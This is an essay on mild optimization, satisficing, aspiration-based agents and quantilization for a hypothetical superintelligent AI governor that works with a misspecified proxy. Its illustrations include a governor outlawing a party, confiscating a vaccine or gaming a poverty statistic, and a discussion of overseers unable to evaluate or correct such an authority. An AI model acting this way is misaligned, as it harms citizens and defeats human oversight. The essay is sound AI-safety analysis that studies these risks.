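# Mild optimization and quantilization for a superintelligent governor

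## An AI that governs with an imperfect statement of what is good

Mild optimization is any method by which an artificial intelligence (AI) pursues an objective without trying to maximize its score. AI safety researchers study it as a precaution against cases where people give an AI a measure of good outcomes that omits something important, and the AI, searching for the highest score, chooses an option that scores very well but does harm. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gives the example of a mild optimizer that is asked to paint one car pink and does so without going on to fill the universe with pink cars.

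Most of this research concerns machines with a single job, but a superintelligent AI might one day govern, which is a different sort of work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) defines superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and could bring about revolutionary advances across much of the economy. Nobody knows how to write down everything a good government should care about, so the values of such an AI would probably be wrong somewhere. Very little published work directly addresses whether it should therefore deliberately stop short of the policy it rates best. Anyone who wants an answer has to apply results from single tasks to government, where some of them may not hold.

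### Oracles, genies and governors

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts advanced AIs into castes, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may reach far into the future. The line between genies and sovereigns is fine, and each caste could more or less imitate the others, so the castes differ more in how people try to control them than in what they can do. The guide points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

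A governor here is a sovereign that continually chooses public policy for a population, without waiting for orders on each choice. A policy is something like a tax law or a lockdown rule, and a programme is a complete set of policies chosen together.

One reason to give up the veto that a genie leaves people is speed. *Superintelligence 15* notes that somebody has to be present to give the instructions and consent to the plans, which could be prohibitively slow, and that AIs that wait for people may lose out to AIs that don't. Arbital adds the political worry that a machine that takes orders tempts whoever gives them for as long as it is in use, whereas a sovereign tempts people mainly while they are building it. Arbital still considers the order-taking machine easier to make safe.

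### Errors about facts and errors about values

The governor ranks policies by a proxy objective, the measure of good outcomes that its designers gave it or that it has learned. The true objective is what it ought to promote. Value misspecification is any difference between the two, and a hidden cost is harm that a policy does but the proxy does not count.

People already use proxies without AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of test scores for education and gross domestic product for welfare. He also explains that a proxy may leave out some of what matters, give the wrong weights to what it includes, or track something that nobody values for its own sake but that usually accompanies what they do value. A governor's proxy could easily have all of these faults at once.

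None of them is a mistake about facts. Suppose a governor expects a lockdown to halve infections, but it cuts them by only a tenth. Next month's figures will show the error, and a competent governor will revise its forecast. Now suppose the forecast was right, but the proxy gives no weight to the loneliness of people who live alone. The governor may predict that loneliness exactly and still not count it. More statistics will not correct the omission, because nothing in the data contradicts the proxy.

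*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the forum LessWrong, makes the same separation with three quantities: what people truly value (V), the formal target that the designers defined (T), and the AI's current estimate of that target (U). Learning brings U closer to T but does not narrow the gap between T and V. In the article's example, an AI's designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence about the target. Later it scans a brain, concludes that the definition favours giving people heroin, and no longer needs the shouts as evidence. If that is right, superintelligence removes the AI's error about the target but not the designers' error in defining it.

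### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper discusses public policy only in general terms, so the job training and lockdown examples below are invented.

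In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. For example, a government might pilot several hundred job-training schemes, measure how much each one raises employment, and adopt the best performer nationwide. That scheme is probably good, but it probably also benefited from luck in its staff, its town or the year of the trial. If true effects and measurement errors both follow bell curves of the same width, a scheme measured at ten points above the mean has an expected true effect only five points above it, so the national rollout will probably raise employment by less than the pilot did.

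But this does not mean the government should have picked a different scheme. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that when goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, taking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this regressional form of the problem the easiest to beat. The solution is to apply Bayes' rule, which here means marking down high scores in proportion to their noise. When the error takes this form, the government should expect less from the top-scoring scheme but still choose it, so this case does not support mild optimization.

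Extremal error is worse. It occurs when the search for a high score leads outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy and the goal moving together. Suppose a governor learned about lockdowns from examples that lasted a few weeks. Within that range, each extra week prevented infections, and the damage to schooling and mental health seemed to grow by a small fixed amount per week, which is how the proxy records it. A lockdown that never ends may then get the highest score. The damage may have been accelerating all along, but too slowly for the short examples to reveal it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the relationship may have been correct for short lockdowns and changed at some threshold, such as when people stop obeying or food stops reaching the shops. They call this a change of regime, and their example is a wind gauge that reads falsely low once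 the wind exceeds what it was designed for.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The same passage suggests an argument for mild optimization, that typical options avoid the problem and optimizing too hard leads away from them. A governor that chose among lockdowns of familiar length would have avoided the problem.

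The causal and adversarial forms arise because a government acts on a society that reacts. In the causal form, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant write that extreme interventions can then achieve less than moderate ones. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the proxy. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of banks that must hold capital reserves of 3 percent. Their accountants rearrange the balance sheet until it shows the highest figure the definition allows. Mildness looks less useful against this form, because a tax lawyer will search the second-best tax law for loopholes as eagerly as the best one.

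### Why the top score attracts errors

The highest of many estimates is probably an overestimate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and *Goodhart's Curse* introduces it with the example of an auction. Every bidder on a ten-dollar item bids ten dollars plus or minus some error. Each bid is right on average, but the winner has probably bid too much.

The more policies a governor compares, the more the highest score tends to overstate that policy's true value. Suppose all the policies are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest score then overstates the truth by an average of about 1.5 points with ten policies, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million. A cabinet compares perhaps ten options, but a superintelligent governor could compare millions. That ability makes it attractive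 as a governor, but also makes the score of its preferred policy less trustworthy.

Overstating the scores does no harm if the options are equally good, but it does when some scores are much less certain than others. In the article's example, five actions are each worth 10 dollars, with errors of about 2 dollars in the estimates, and another five are each worth minus 20 dollars, with errors of about 100. One of the bad five will have the highest estimate roughly nine times in ten. For a government, the first five might be adjustments to existing law and the others sweeping, untried reforms. A maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected proxy score, will tend to choose the sweeping reforms if it takes its estimates at face value.

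A sensible governor would discount uncertain estimates rather than take them at face value. But as the article says, this remedy assumes a sound prior (the expectation held before seeing the estimates) and a sound measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A search over a very large space will find the places where either is badly off. The discount also covers only uncertainty that the governor recognizes. If the proxy omits loneliness, the calculation contains no estimate of loneliness to discount.

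The harm from optimizing an imperfect proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. Which distribution fits a governor's proxy is an empirical question, and much of the case for mild optimization depends on the answer.

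### How governing differs from a single task

Some of the protection that researchers expect from limited tasks comes from the tasks rather than the machine. A task in Arbital's sense can be finished with bounded effort inside a limited region of space and time, and further effort after that should earn no credit. A tax system is never finished. There is another budget next year and always some way to raise the score a little more, so a governor will have a stopping point only if its designers specify one.

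Governing also affects many values at once. Arbital suggests that adequately describing "cure cancer", including not killing patients or causing other side effects, might be simpler than describing everything that matters. A governor needs something much closer to the full description, because nearly everything people care about competes for the land, money and time that it allocates. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model assumes that resources are finite and every good requires some of them. In that model, maximizing the proxy drives each good it omits to its lowest possible level. A government that can tax and conscript can take resources from almost all such goods, whereas a machine that paints cars can take them from only a few.

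A governor also changes the people who would judge it, whereas painting a car pink barely changes its owner's taste in cars. A governor sets the school curriculum, regulates broadcasters and decides which towns grow, so after thirty years it has partly shaped the citizens who approve of its record. Their contentment could mean that it governed well, or that it raised a population which no longer misses what it took away. This is a large-scale case of causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simpler example of a regulator that places windmills according to a model of the wind and builds so many that the wind changes.

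### Nobody above the governor

A machine with a task can ask its user. A governor could also describe its plans in advance, but *Superintelligence 15* doubts that this would help much. Any description of the future leaves out most of it, so the AI has to choose what to mention. It can warn people about features that it suspects they would dislike. If it is wrong about their values and does not know how, it has no reason to mention the feature that would alarm them.

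*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is the fullest treatment of this difficulty. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal cognitive abilities, and he asks what happens when they don't. His test case is a superintelligent authority more limited than a full governor. Its domain is constitutionally restricted, humans can override it and periodically decide whether to reauthorize it, and it at least tries to fulfil its mandate. He judges it on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition.

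| Dimension | What it requires | What goes wrong | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons offered for the use of power | The reasoning exceeds what human minds can follow | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect decisions, demand justifications and impose sanctions | All three abilities weaken together | Contingent on technical progress |
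| Corrigibility | People can correct the agent or shut it down | The agent must accept limits that it could overcome | Contingent, though contested |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest what the agent does | The capability gap itself gives the agent an unchecked power to interfere | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively | Better performance keeps justifying a wider mandate | Structural, better design may help |
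| Institutional resilience | Failures stay contained | One agent is a single point of failure | Structural, better design may help |

Four of the six therefore fail structurally: the failure comes from the gap in ability and persists however people build the institution. Subsidiarity shows how this can happen without bad faith. The boundaries between domains are blurred to begin with, and legislatures that see the AI doing well lawfully give it more authority. In a crisis, the AI exceeds its mandate, and the results are good enough that everyone ratifies them afterwards.

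Rost also claims that the checks stop being independent. A central bank that explains itself badly can still have to answer to a legislature that understands monetary policy and can replace its leadership. With a superintelligent authority, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the agent for themselves, so all three fail if the overseers lose that ability. Judging the authority by its results does not easily solve this problem, because it can foresee and shape the metrics people use to assess its record, and it may be the only party able to tell whether those metrics still capture what people care about.

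One could object that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to condemn an unelected superior mind. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions (central banks, for instance, largely pass on accountability). This suggests the framework wasn't rigged, but it leaves the choice of standards open. He also allows that if the AI's reasoning is hidden but not beyond human understanding, the legitimacy failure becomes an engineering problem. And because he counts corrigibility among the contingent failures, he does not show that nobody could switch the authority off. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that people might be able to switch it off but unable to tell when they should, which is bad enough if the governor has wrong values. Any protection against hidden costs would then have to come from how the governor chooses its actions.

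### The question, stated exactly

Let U(p) be the proxy score of a policy p and C(p) its hidden cost, on the same scale, so that its true value is U(p) − C(p). A maximizer picks the top-scoring policy, p\*. A milder method picks some other policy, m, with a lower score. By simple rearrangement, m does better by the true objective exactly when

C(p\*) − C(m) > U(p\*) − U(m).

A milder choice is better than the top-scoring policy only if it avoids more hidden harm than it gives up in proxy score. If the top policy scores 100 with a hidden harm of 30, and the milder choice scores 90 with a hidden harm of 5, the milder choice is better, 85 to 70. If the top policy's hidden harm is only 12, the top policy is better, 88 to 85. For a method that chooses partly at random, the comparison uses its average score and average hidden harm.

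The governor knows the right-hand side of the inequality but not the left. If it knew the hidden costs, it would subtract them and maximize what remained. Its designers can say only in general terms where hidden costs lie. The question is when, given only that information, the governor would do better on the true objective by deliberately choosing a policy it ranks below the best. Satisficing and quantilizing are two proposals for how to choose such a policy. Satisficing accepts any policy that scores above a set threshold, and quantilizing draws at random from the better-scoring part of a range of presumably safe policies.

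*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker one, that maximizing a proxy achieves less than maximizing the true goal would, is a tautology. The stronger one, that pushing harder on the proxy eventually makes things worse, is false for some pairs of proxy and goal. Neth gives an example with two equally important goods, happiness and beauty, where more of one eventually means less of the other. The best feasible mix contains about 3.32 units of each, or 6.64 in total. A maximizer whose proxy counts only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a heavy loss for a society that started with 3 units of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The balanced mix would have been better for both societies, but a mild optimizer with the same proxy cannot aim at it and might at best land nearer to it.

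Governing mildly is also different from governing less. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* states a version of the old case for limited government, that the legal system's job is not necessarily to optimize society but to give citizens a predictable environment in which to optimize their own lives. Limited government concerns how many domains the governor enters and how many commands it issues. Mildness concerns optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the governor's method of choice favours the top of the ranking within whatever domains it has. A governor could run schools, hospitals, farms and courts and still be mild, if in each it chose a policy well below its top-ranked one. Another could control only the currency, but search every possible monetary rule for the one with the highest score and impose that rule's hidden harms on everyone who uses money.

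## Satisficing: settling for a policy that is good enough

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing. Byron, in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, lists computer science, political science and evolutionary biology among the fields it has influenced. Simon's version concerns when to stop looking. Someone selling a house doesn't know what next month's buyers will offer, and waiting for them has a cost, so she might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, reports a consensus among philosophers that stopping this way can be reasonable.

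A superintelligent governor has less need than a person to stop searching early, since it can compare millions of programmes quickly. Its designers would make it satisfice to keep it away from programmes whose high scores conceal harm. They could write "good enough" into the utility function (the numbers by which the governor values outcomes), into the test that a programme has to pass, or into the search for programmes, and the three resulting governors would behave differently. Suppose, in an invented example, that each is told to keep poverty below 5 percent, and that a household counts as poor in the official statistics if its income is under 60 percent of the median.

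### Capping the utility function

Under a cap, the governor's utility is 1 if poverty stays below 5 percent and 0 otherwise. Lowering poverty to 3 percent adds no utility, so the governor might seem to have no reason to do more once poverty reaches 4.9 percent.

But the governor can't be certain that any programme will work, so it ranks programmes by expected utility, which here is just the probability of success. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this with the machine that has to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, and some further precaution can always raise the chance slightly. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses slightly more energy, the machine will use all the energy it can get.

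A higher child benefit might give the governor a 97 percent chance of success, and adding a reserve fund for recessions might raise that to 99. The remaining risks include a banking crisis, a failed harvest, or an election won by a party that wants to cut benefits. The governor can reduce each of them a little by storing ten years' worth of grain, monitoring every household's bank account, or outlawing the party. Each step may add only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of success, but the capped utility function doesn't penalize any of them.

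The designers could subtract a small penalty for public spending from the governor's score. The governor would then stop building grain stores once the penalty for the next one exceeded the hundredth of a point it would add. But it would still outlaw the party, because doing so costs the treasury almost nothing. A penalty restrains the governor only where someone thought to impose one, so it doesn't prevent harms nobody foresaw.

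### Accepting anything above a threshold

Alternatively, the designers could leave the utility function unchanged and let the governor adopt any programme with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Arbital grants that this rule at least permits mildness. The child benefit has a 97 percent chance of success, so the governor may adopt it and stop there. But the rule also permits the programme with the grain stores and the outlawed party.

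A threshold by itself gives no better worst-case guarantee than maximizing does. If any programme passes the threshold, so does the top-scoring one, p\*, which a maximizer would choose. The worst programme the rule allows is therefore at least as bad as p\* by the true objective. It can be worse, because another passing programme may do just as much hidden harm as p\* and score lower.

A programme can also do harm without being extreme. Suppose the median income is 30,000, which puts the poverty line at 18,000. If a governor lowers middle incomes until the median is 24,000, the line falls to 14,400. Families living on 15,000 then stop counting as poor, although they are no better off. This programme could pass with a probability of exactly 95 percent.

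The threshold determines which programmes are good enough but not how the governor chooses among them, and the outcome depends on that choice. Arbital points out that at many steps in a machine's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. The governor may also be able to meet the threshold by building a separate maximizer and handing it the job.

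The designers also have to decide how to define the threshold. Tucker distinguishes an absolute standard, such as 50 units of goodness, from a relative one, such as 90 percent of the best available option. A relative threshold suits a governor badly because the governor has to find the best programme before it can work out what 90 percent of it is, and the threshold rises whenever its search finds something better. An absolute threshold stays fixed, but a war or a crop failure can make it unreachable. If the designers then tell the governor to get as close as it can, it will act as a maximizer during the emergency.

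### Stopping at the first acceptable programme

Simon's own rule is to examine programmes one at a time and adopt the first that passes. This can give real protection against the optimizer's curse. In the earlier case of equally good policies, whose scores had a typical error of one point, the best of a million scores overstated the truth by about 4.9 points. If the governor instead takes the first policy that scores at least 1.5 points above the true value, it will on average examine about 15 policies and accept one whose score is about 1.9 points too high, however many policies it leaves unexamined.

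The calculation assumes that the order of search is unrelated to the errors. A well-designed search usually looks at the most promising candidates first, so the first acceptable policy will be near the top of the ranking and the governor will be close to a maximizer, only with less searching. A search that starts with the policies that are simplest to describe might reach "confiscate all savings and share them equally" long before it reaches an 800-page reform of housing benefit.

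Starting the search from existing law and moving outward by small amendments would often be safest, but the governor then inherits whatever is wrong with existing law. If the law already allows the police to jail people for sleeping in the street, a small amendment could let them jail more people, and measured poverty would fall because household surveys usually leave out prisoners. The designers might instead have the governor draw candidates at random from the programmes that human governments would choose and accept the first one that scores above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing.

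### Aspirations: targets without "more is better"

A satisficer still treats a higher score on its objective as better, but settles for less than the maximum. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drops the assumption that higher is better. Its agents receive target ranges, which the project calls aspirations. For example, an AI that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Three degrees of cooling would then be as much a failure as three degrees of warming. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the project's working notes.

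Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the mathematics in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, which they corrected slightly in February 2025. Their agent moves through a finite number of states and can never return to one it has left. It knows the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Each move changes one or more measured quantities, and the agent keeps a running total of each. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable points is also acceptable. In the paper's example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

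The agent needs to know which expected totals it can still reach from each state. With many quantities this region has a complicated shape, so the algorithm works inside a simpler one, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. The corners are the results of d + 1 reference decision rules that the agent could follow from that state onward. At each state the agent then goes through these steps:

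1. It picks several candidate actions. It chooses one of them freely from everything it could do, and the others because they pull the totals towards the various corners.
2. It gives each candidate a target of its own, by shifting the current target until it fits inside what that action can achieve and shrinking it if necessary.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that their targets, averaged, lie within the current target. Among the probabilities that work, it prefers those that make the freely chosen action most likely.
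4. It draws an action, carries it out, sees which state results, and translates the action's target into a target for that state.

An example with one quantity shows how the last step works. Suppose poverty stands at 9 percent and the governor aims to lower it by an average of 5 points over two annual budgets. The first budget will lower poverty by 3 points in an ordinary year and by 1 point in a recession, and the two are equally likely. The second budget could lower it by a further 0 to 5 points after an ordinary year, but only by 0 to 3 after a recession. The average fall over both years could therefore be anything from 2 to 6 points, and the target of 5 lies three quarters of the way along that range. The algorithm keeps this proportion for the second budget, so the governor aims for three quarters of 5 points (3.75) after an ordinary year and three quarters of 3 points (2.25) after a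 recession. The total fall is then 6.75 or 3.25 points, which averages 5.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals always fall within the user's set, provided the set overlaps the region that the reference rules span. They also show that if the set is feasible at all, some choice of reference rules spans a region that overlaps it. Computing time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states and polynomially with the number of quantities. They could not prove a bound for the procedure that finds the reference rules, but in experiments on random branching environments, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities.

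These results assume that the agent's model of the world is correct. Nobody has a list of every state a country could be in, with the right probabilities, so for a governor the proof shows only what the method would achieve with a correct model. That is still useful, because a governor with a correct model could still have misspecified values. The guarantee also covers only averages. In the example, poverty ends at 2.25 percent after an ordinary year and 5.75 percent after a recession, so it averages 4 percent but exceeds the 5 percent limit half the time.

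Designers can avoid this by turning the quantities into events. Dima and colleagues describe targets of the form "each of these good events has probability at least α, and each of these bad events has probability at most β". A governor could then be required to keep poverty below 5 percent with a probability of at least 0.95, and the probability of famine below one in a thousand. This brings back the threshold rule, now for several goals at once, so outlawing the party becomes acceptable again. To exclude it by the same method, the designers would have to put an upper limit on the probability of success, say 0.99. The governor would then have to leave at least a 1 percent chance of failing the poor, and the designers would have to defend this strange requirement in public.

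### What to do with the remaining freedom

There are usually many ways to reach a range, and only one or a few ways to reach a maximum. SatisfIA regards this as the chief attraction of aspirations, because the agent can choose the safer ways, but the benefit depends on the agent using its freedom for that purpose. The proof by Dima and colleagues works even if the agent picks its candidate actions arbitrarily, so it can't by itself rule out a harmful choice. A governor could hit an average poverty target by tossing a coin each year between the harshest budget available and the most lavish. It could also hit the target by lowering the median income. SatisfIA presents aspirations as a way to reduce the risk from Goodhart's law, and they do limit how far the governor pushes a measure, but they don't limit the methods it uses.

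Dima and colleagues suggest several ways to choose among the acceptable actions. One is to keep the variance of the totals small, which would have helped in the recession. Another is to stay close to a default decision rule, perhaps one the agent learned by watching people do similar work.

They also propose a measure called disordering potential, which is the greatest unpredictability (the Shannon entropy of the future course of events) that the agent could cause from a given state if it malfunctioned or set out to do so. A governor that used this measure would be reluctant to run the food supply, the payment system and the police from a single control centre, even if the centre worked perfectly and did no harm. Nobody has to list the harms in advance, so the measure is more promising against hidden harms than adding another item to the proxy.

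But a safety criterion can be wrong too, and a governor that minimized disordering potential would still be maximizing. It might prefer a population that never travels or starts a business. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against minimizing any of these criteria. They combine the criteria into a single penalty g(a) for each action a, and the agent picks an action at random with probability proportional to exp(−βg(a)). When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent concentrates on the actions with the lowest penalty. The paper gives no formula for choosing β.

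### Floors and ceilings for health, liberty and income

The designers of a governor might set aspirations for a whole society, such as an average healthy lifespan between 70 and 85 years, a median income between 25,000 and 40,000, and no more than 0.2 percent of adults detained or confined at home on an average day.

The floors do give some protection to the goods that the proxy omits. In the theorem that Neth discusses, a maximizer always has a use for resources taken from those goods. A governor with these aspirations has no such use for them once people live to 72 and earn 27,000, so it has no reason to clear the last forest to add a month to the average lifespan.

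However, this protection depends on setting the floors well below the best the country can achieve. If the highest median income it can reach is 25,500, a floor of 25,000 leaves the governor almost no choice of programme, and the governor will sacrifice forests, leisure and everything else outside the list nearly as much as a maximizer would. A politician who raises the floors every year to show progress will therefore remove the protection without noticing. Somebody also has to lower the floors when a disaster makes them impossible to meet.

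Convexity causes a different problem. A society might be content with high taxes and generous public services, or with low taxes and modest ones, but dislike the half-built services in between. A convex set that contains the first two arrangements must also contain their average. The aspirations also apply to expected totals, so the algorithm treats a coin toss between two arrangements as equivalent to their average, although citizens will live under one or the other.

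The ceilings are harder to justify than the floors. Few people would object to a limit on detention, but a limit on healthy lifespan looks perverse. The argument for one is that a programme predicted to achieve an average of 120 healthy years is probably outside the range in which anyone has seen how lifespan affects the rest of life, and extremal Goodhart errors occur outside that range. But a governor with an 85-year ceiling would also have to reject a cheap, harmless cure for heart disease if it raised the average to 86.

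### The objection that satisficing wastes good for no reason

Philosophers have debated such refusals for decades, mostly with humans in mind. In the 1980s Michael Slote defended people who knowingly choose less than the best, such as someone who turns down a snack that would do her good, or someone who accepts less than the highest possible offer for a house. The corresponding theory in ethics, satisficing consequentialism, holds roughly that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough.

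In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the theory and argues that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a charity is about to hand out a free vaccine that would bring society to a value of 100, but the governor confiscates it and society ends up at 90. If the threshold is 80, the governor has done nothing wrong by the satisficing standard, even though it deliberately made people worse off.

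Some defenders of satisficing reply that morality shouldn't demand too much personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this doesn't rescue the theory, and it would be little use to an AI governor, which has no savings or free time to give up. A more recent version by Richard Yetter Chappell limits the amount of willpower that morality can require. Slater examines that version in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* and is not persuaded. Even if it works for humans, it doesn't justify satisficing by a machine.

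Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* breaks the most common objection into two premises. The first, Sufficiency, is that we always have some reason to choose a better option over one that is merely good enough. The second, Necessity, is that when we have such a reason, we may choose the worse option only if there is also some reason to choose it over the better one. Together they imply that nobody who knows all the facts may satisfice.

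Tucker accepts Sufficiency and rejects Necessity. He argues that a reason can require an act or only justify it. The pain of an operation requires us to avoid the operation unless something outweighs the pain, such as the need to save your life. The benefit of a snack justifies eating it, but perhaps doesn't make it wrong to leave it on the plate. On the view he formulates for satisficers, the extra value of a better option requires us to take it if the alternative isn't good enough, and only justifies taking it if the alternative is. He also answers the complaint that a satisficer has no reason to pass over the best option. The goodness of 9 million units of well-being is already a strong reason to choose an option that contains them, even if another option contains 9 million and one.

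Tucker claims only that neither side has a good argument, which seems fair for private choices. But he counts an option as good enough when the agent who chooses it is well off. A person may give up some of her own pleasure. It is much harder to see how an official could give up some of other people's well-being on the grounds that they already have enough, particularly when up to 5 percent of them are poor. A governor that settles for less than the best policy needs a competing reason to do so.

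### Whether fear of one's own errors is a competing reason

Tucker calls it motivated submaximization when an agent aims at as much of some good as possible but accepts less of it because of a competing consideration. He thinks this is far easier to defend than satisficing proper, in which the agent aims at "good enough" for its own sake. The usual motives are that there is no best option, that the agent has special ties to particular people, that the goods can't be compared, or that the best option would violate someone's rights.

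Fear of error isn't on this list. Tucker deliberately sets ignorance aside by considering only agents who know their options and how they rank. The governor knows how its programmes rank by the proxy but not by the true objective. Tucker doesn't discuss this situation, but one can still apply his tests for a competing consideration to it. The consideration must consist at least partly of something other than what makes the best option good, and it must not also be a reason to choose that option.

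Hidden costs pass the test of independence because they are harms the proxy leaves out. They pass the other test only if the top-scoring programme probably does more hidden harm than the milder one. If a governor expects the same hidden costs from every programme, they cancel out and give it no reason to prefer the milder one. So besides admitting that it could be wrong, the governor or its designers need a reason to think the risk of hidden harm rises towards the top of the ranking, for instance because the top programmes are the least like anything people have tried.

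A governor with such grounds isn't settling for less, since it expects the milder programme to do better by the true objective. Tucker, following Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan, doesn't count people as satisficing if they make a habit of aiming at "good enough" in order to get the best results overall. Designers who install a mild rule for this reason are optimizing indirectly, so the charge of wasting good for no reason doesn't apply to them.

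It still applies to some of the decisions their rule permits. The governor that confiscated the vaccine was above its threshold, and fear of hidden costs doesn't explain the confiscation, because the governor had no particular grounds to think the vaccine unsafe. Bradley asks satisficers for a version of their view that rules out gratuitously preventing good. A governor's designers could try to supply one by adding a condition to the bare threshold that lets the governor pass over a higher-scoring programme only if it can name some way in which that programme is riskier or less familiar than the one it adopts.

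### What God's reasons have to do with it

The same distinction comes up in the philosophy of religion, where the ruler makes no mistakes. Some atheists argue that a perfect God would create the best possible world, and that this world plainly isn't it. Robert Adams answered in 1972 that God might create a lesser world out of love for the particular creatures who live in it. Bruce Langtry answered that there may be no best world, because for every world God could create there is a better one.

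Klaas Kraay argued in 2013 that some prominent replies of this kind rely on divine satisficing, and that nobody had shown this notion to be coherent or proper. Tucker agrees with him about satisficing but denies that the replies rely on it. In Adams's account, God has a competing reason, love for certain creatures, and in Langtry's, the reason is that no best option exists. In *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?* (2019), Kraay responds that it is far from clear that such reasons can defeat the arguments for atheism.

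Neither reason is much use to a governor. People want a government to be impartial, so it can't justify a worse programme by its love for the citizens who benefit from it. The absence of a best option is the more relevant reason. If the governor with the capped utility function can always make success slightly more likely, it is in a position like that of Langtry's God, and most philosophers who discuss such cases think that an agent may then stop at some high but arbitrary point. In practice, though, a country's resources are limited, so the programme that uses all of them is the best one.

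An omniscient God, however, knows the true value of every world and doesn't rely on a proxy, so God would have no need to pass over a better world as a hedge against being wrong about what matters. The governor may well be wrong about that, so it can have a good reason for restraint even if Kraay is right that God would have none.

### What the governor owes to those who lose by its caution

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, the poverty rate is 4.9 percent and a programme would lower it to 3 percent. The governor rejects the programme because it is unlike anything people have tried. About 950,000 people stay poor as a result. They may have no say in the decision, and the precaution mostly protects other people.

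A drug regulator does something similar when it holds back a new medicine until the trials finish. Some patients die waiting, so that others don't die of an unsafe drug. Most people accept this, but only because the trials are running. Likewise, a governor that holds back a programme because it may have hidden harms owes it to the 950,000 to try to find out whether it does. It could run the programme in a few districts for some years and ask people there about parts of their lives that the governor's statistics don't cover.

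The governor also owes it to the people left poor to consider who they are. A limit on the national poverty rate allows the same families to be poor every year, indefinitely, for the sake of everyone's safety. A minimum income for each household would prevent this, and so would a rule that no group has to bear the burden of the governor's caution for more than a few years. Where familiar policies such as cash payments can make up part of the loss, the governor has no excuse for withholding them, since its fears about the untried programme don't apply to them. If the trials reveal no hidden harm and the governor still refuses the programme, it is in the same position as when it confiscated the vaccine.

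## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better policies

A satisficing governor may adopt any programme above its threshold, including the most dangerous one. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that chooses at random among those programmes. She called it a quantilizer and presented it in 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. Unlike a bare threshold, quantilizing has a proven limit on the expected hidden harm.

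### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy objective, a base distribution and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives each option a probability, and the designers pick it so that a random draw from it would be acceptably safe. MIRI's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For a governor, the base might consist of the programmes that human governments would adopt, weighted in the same way. Finding a good base is difficult, but suppose for now that the designers have one. The governor then takes three steps:

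1. It ranks the programmes in the base from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, and stops when the total reaches q.
3. It discards everything below that point and draws one of the remaining programmes at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

With q = 1, the governor discards nothing and imitates the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring programme in the base. It never adopts a programme that has zero probability under the base.

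The "top 10 percent" here means the highest-scoring programmes that together make up 10 percent of the probability, however many programmes that is. If human governments would adopt a modest pension reform one time in ten, and that reform scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will adopt it every time.

### The bound on hidden harm

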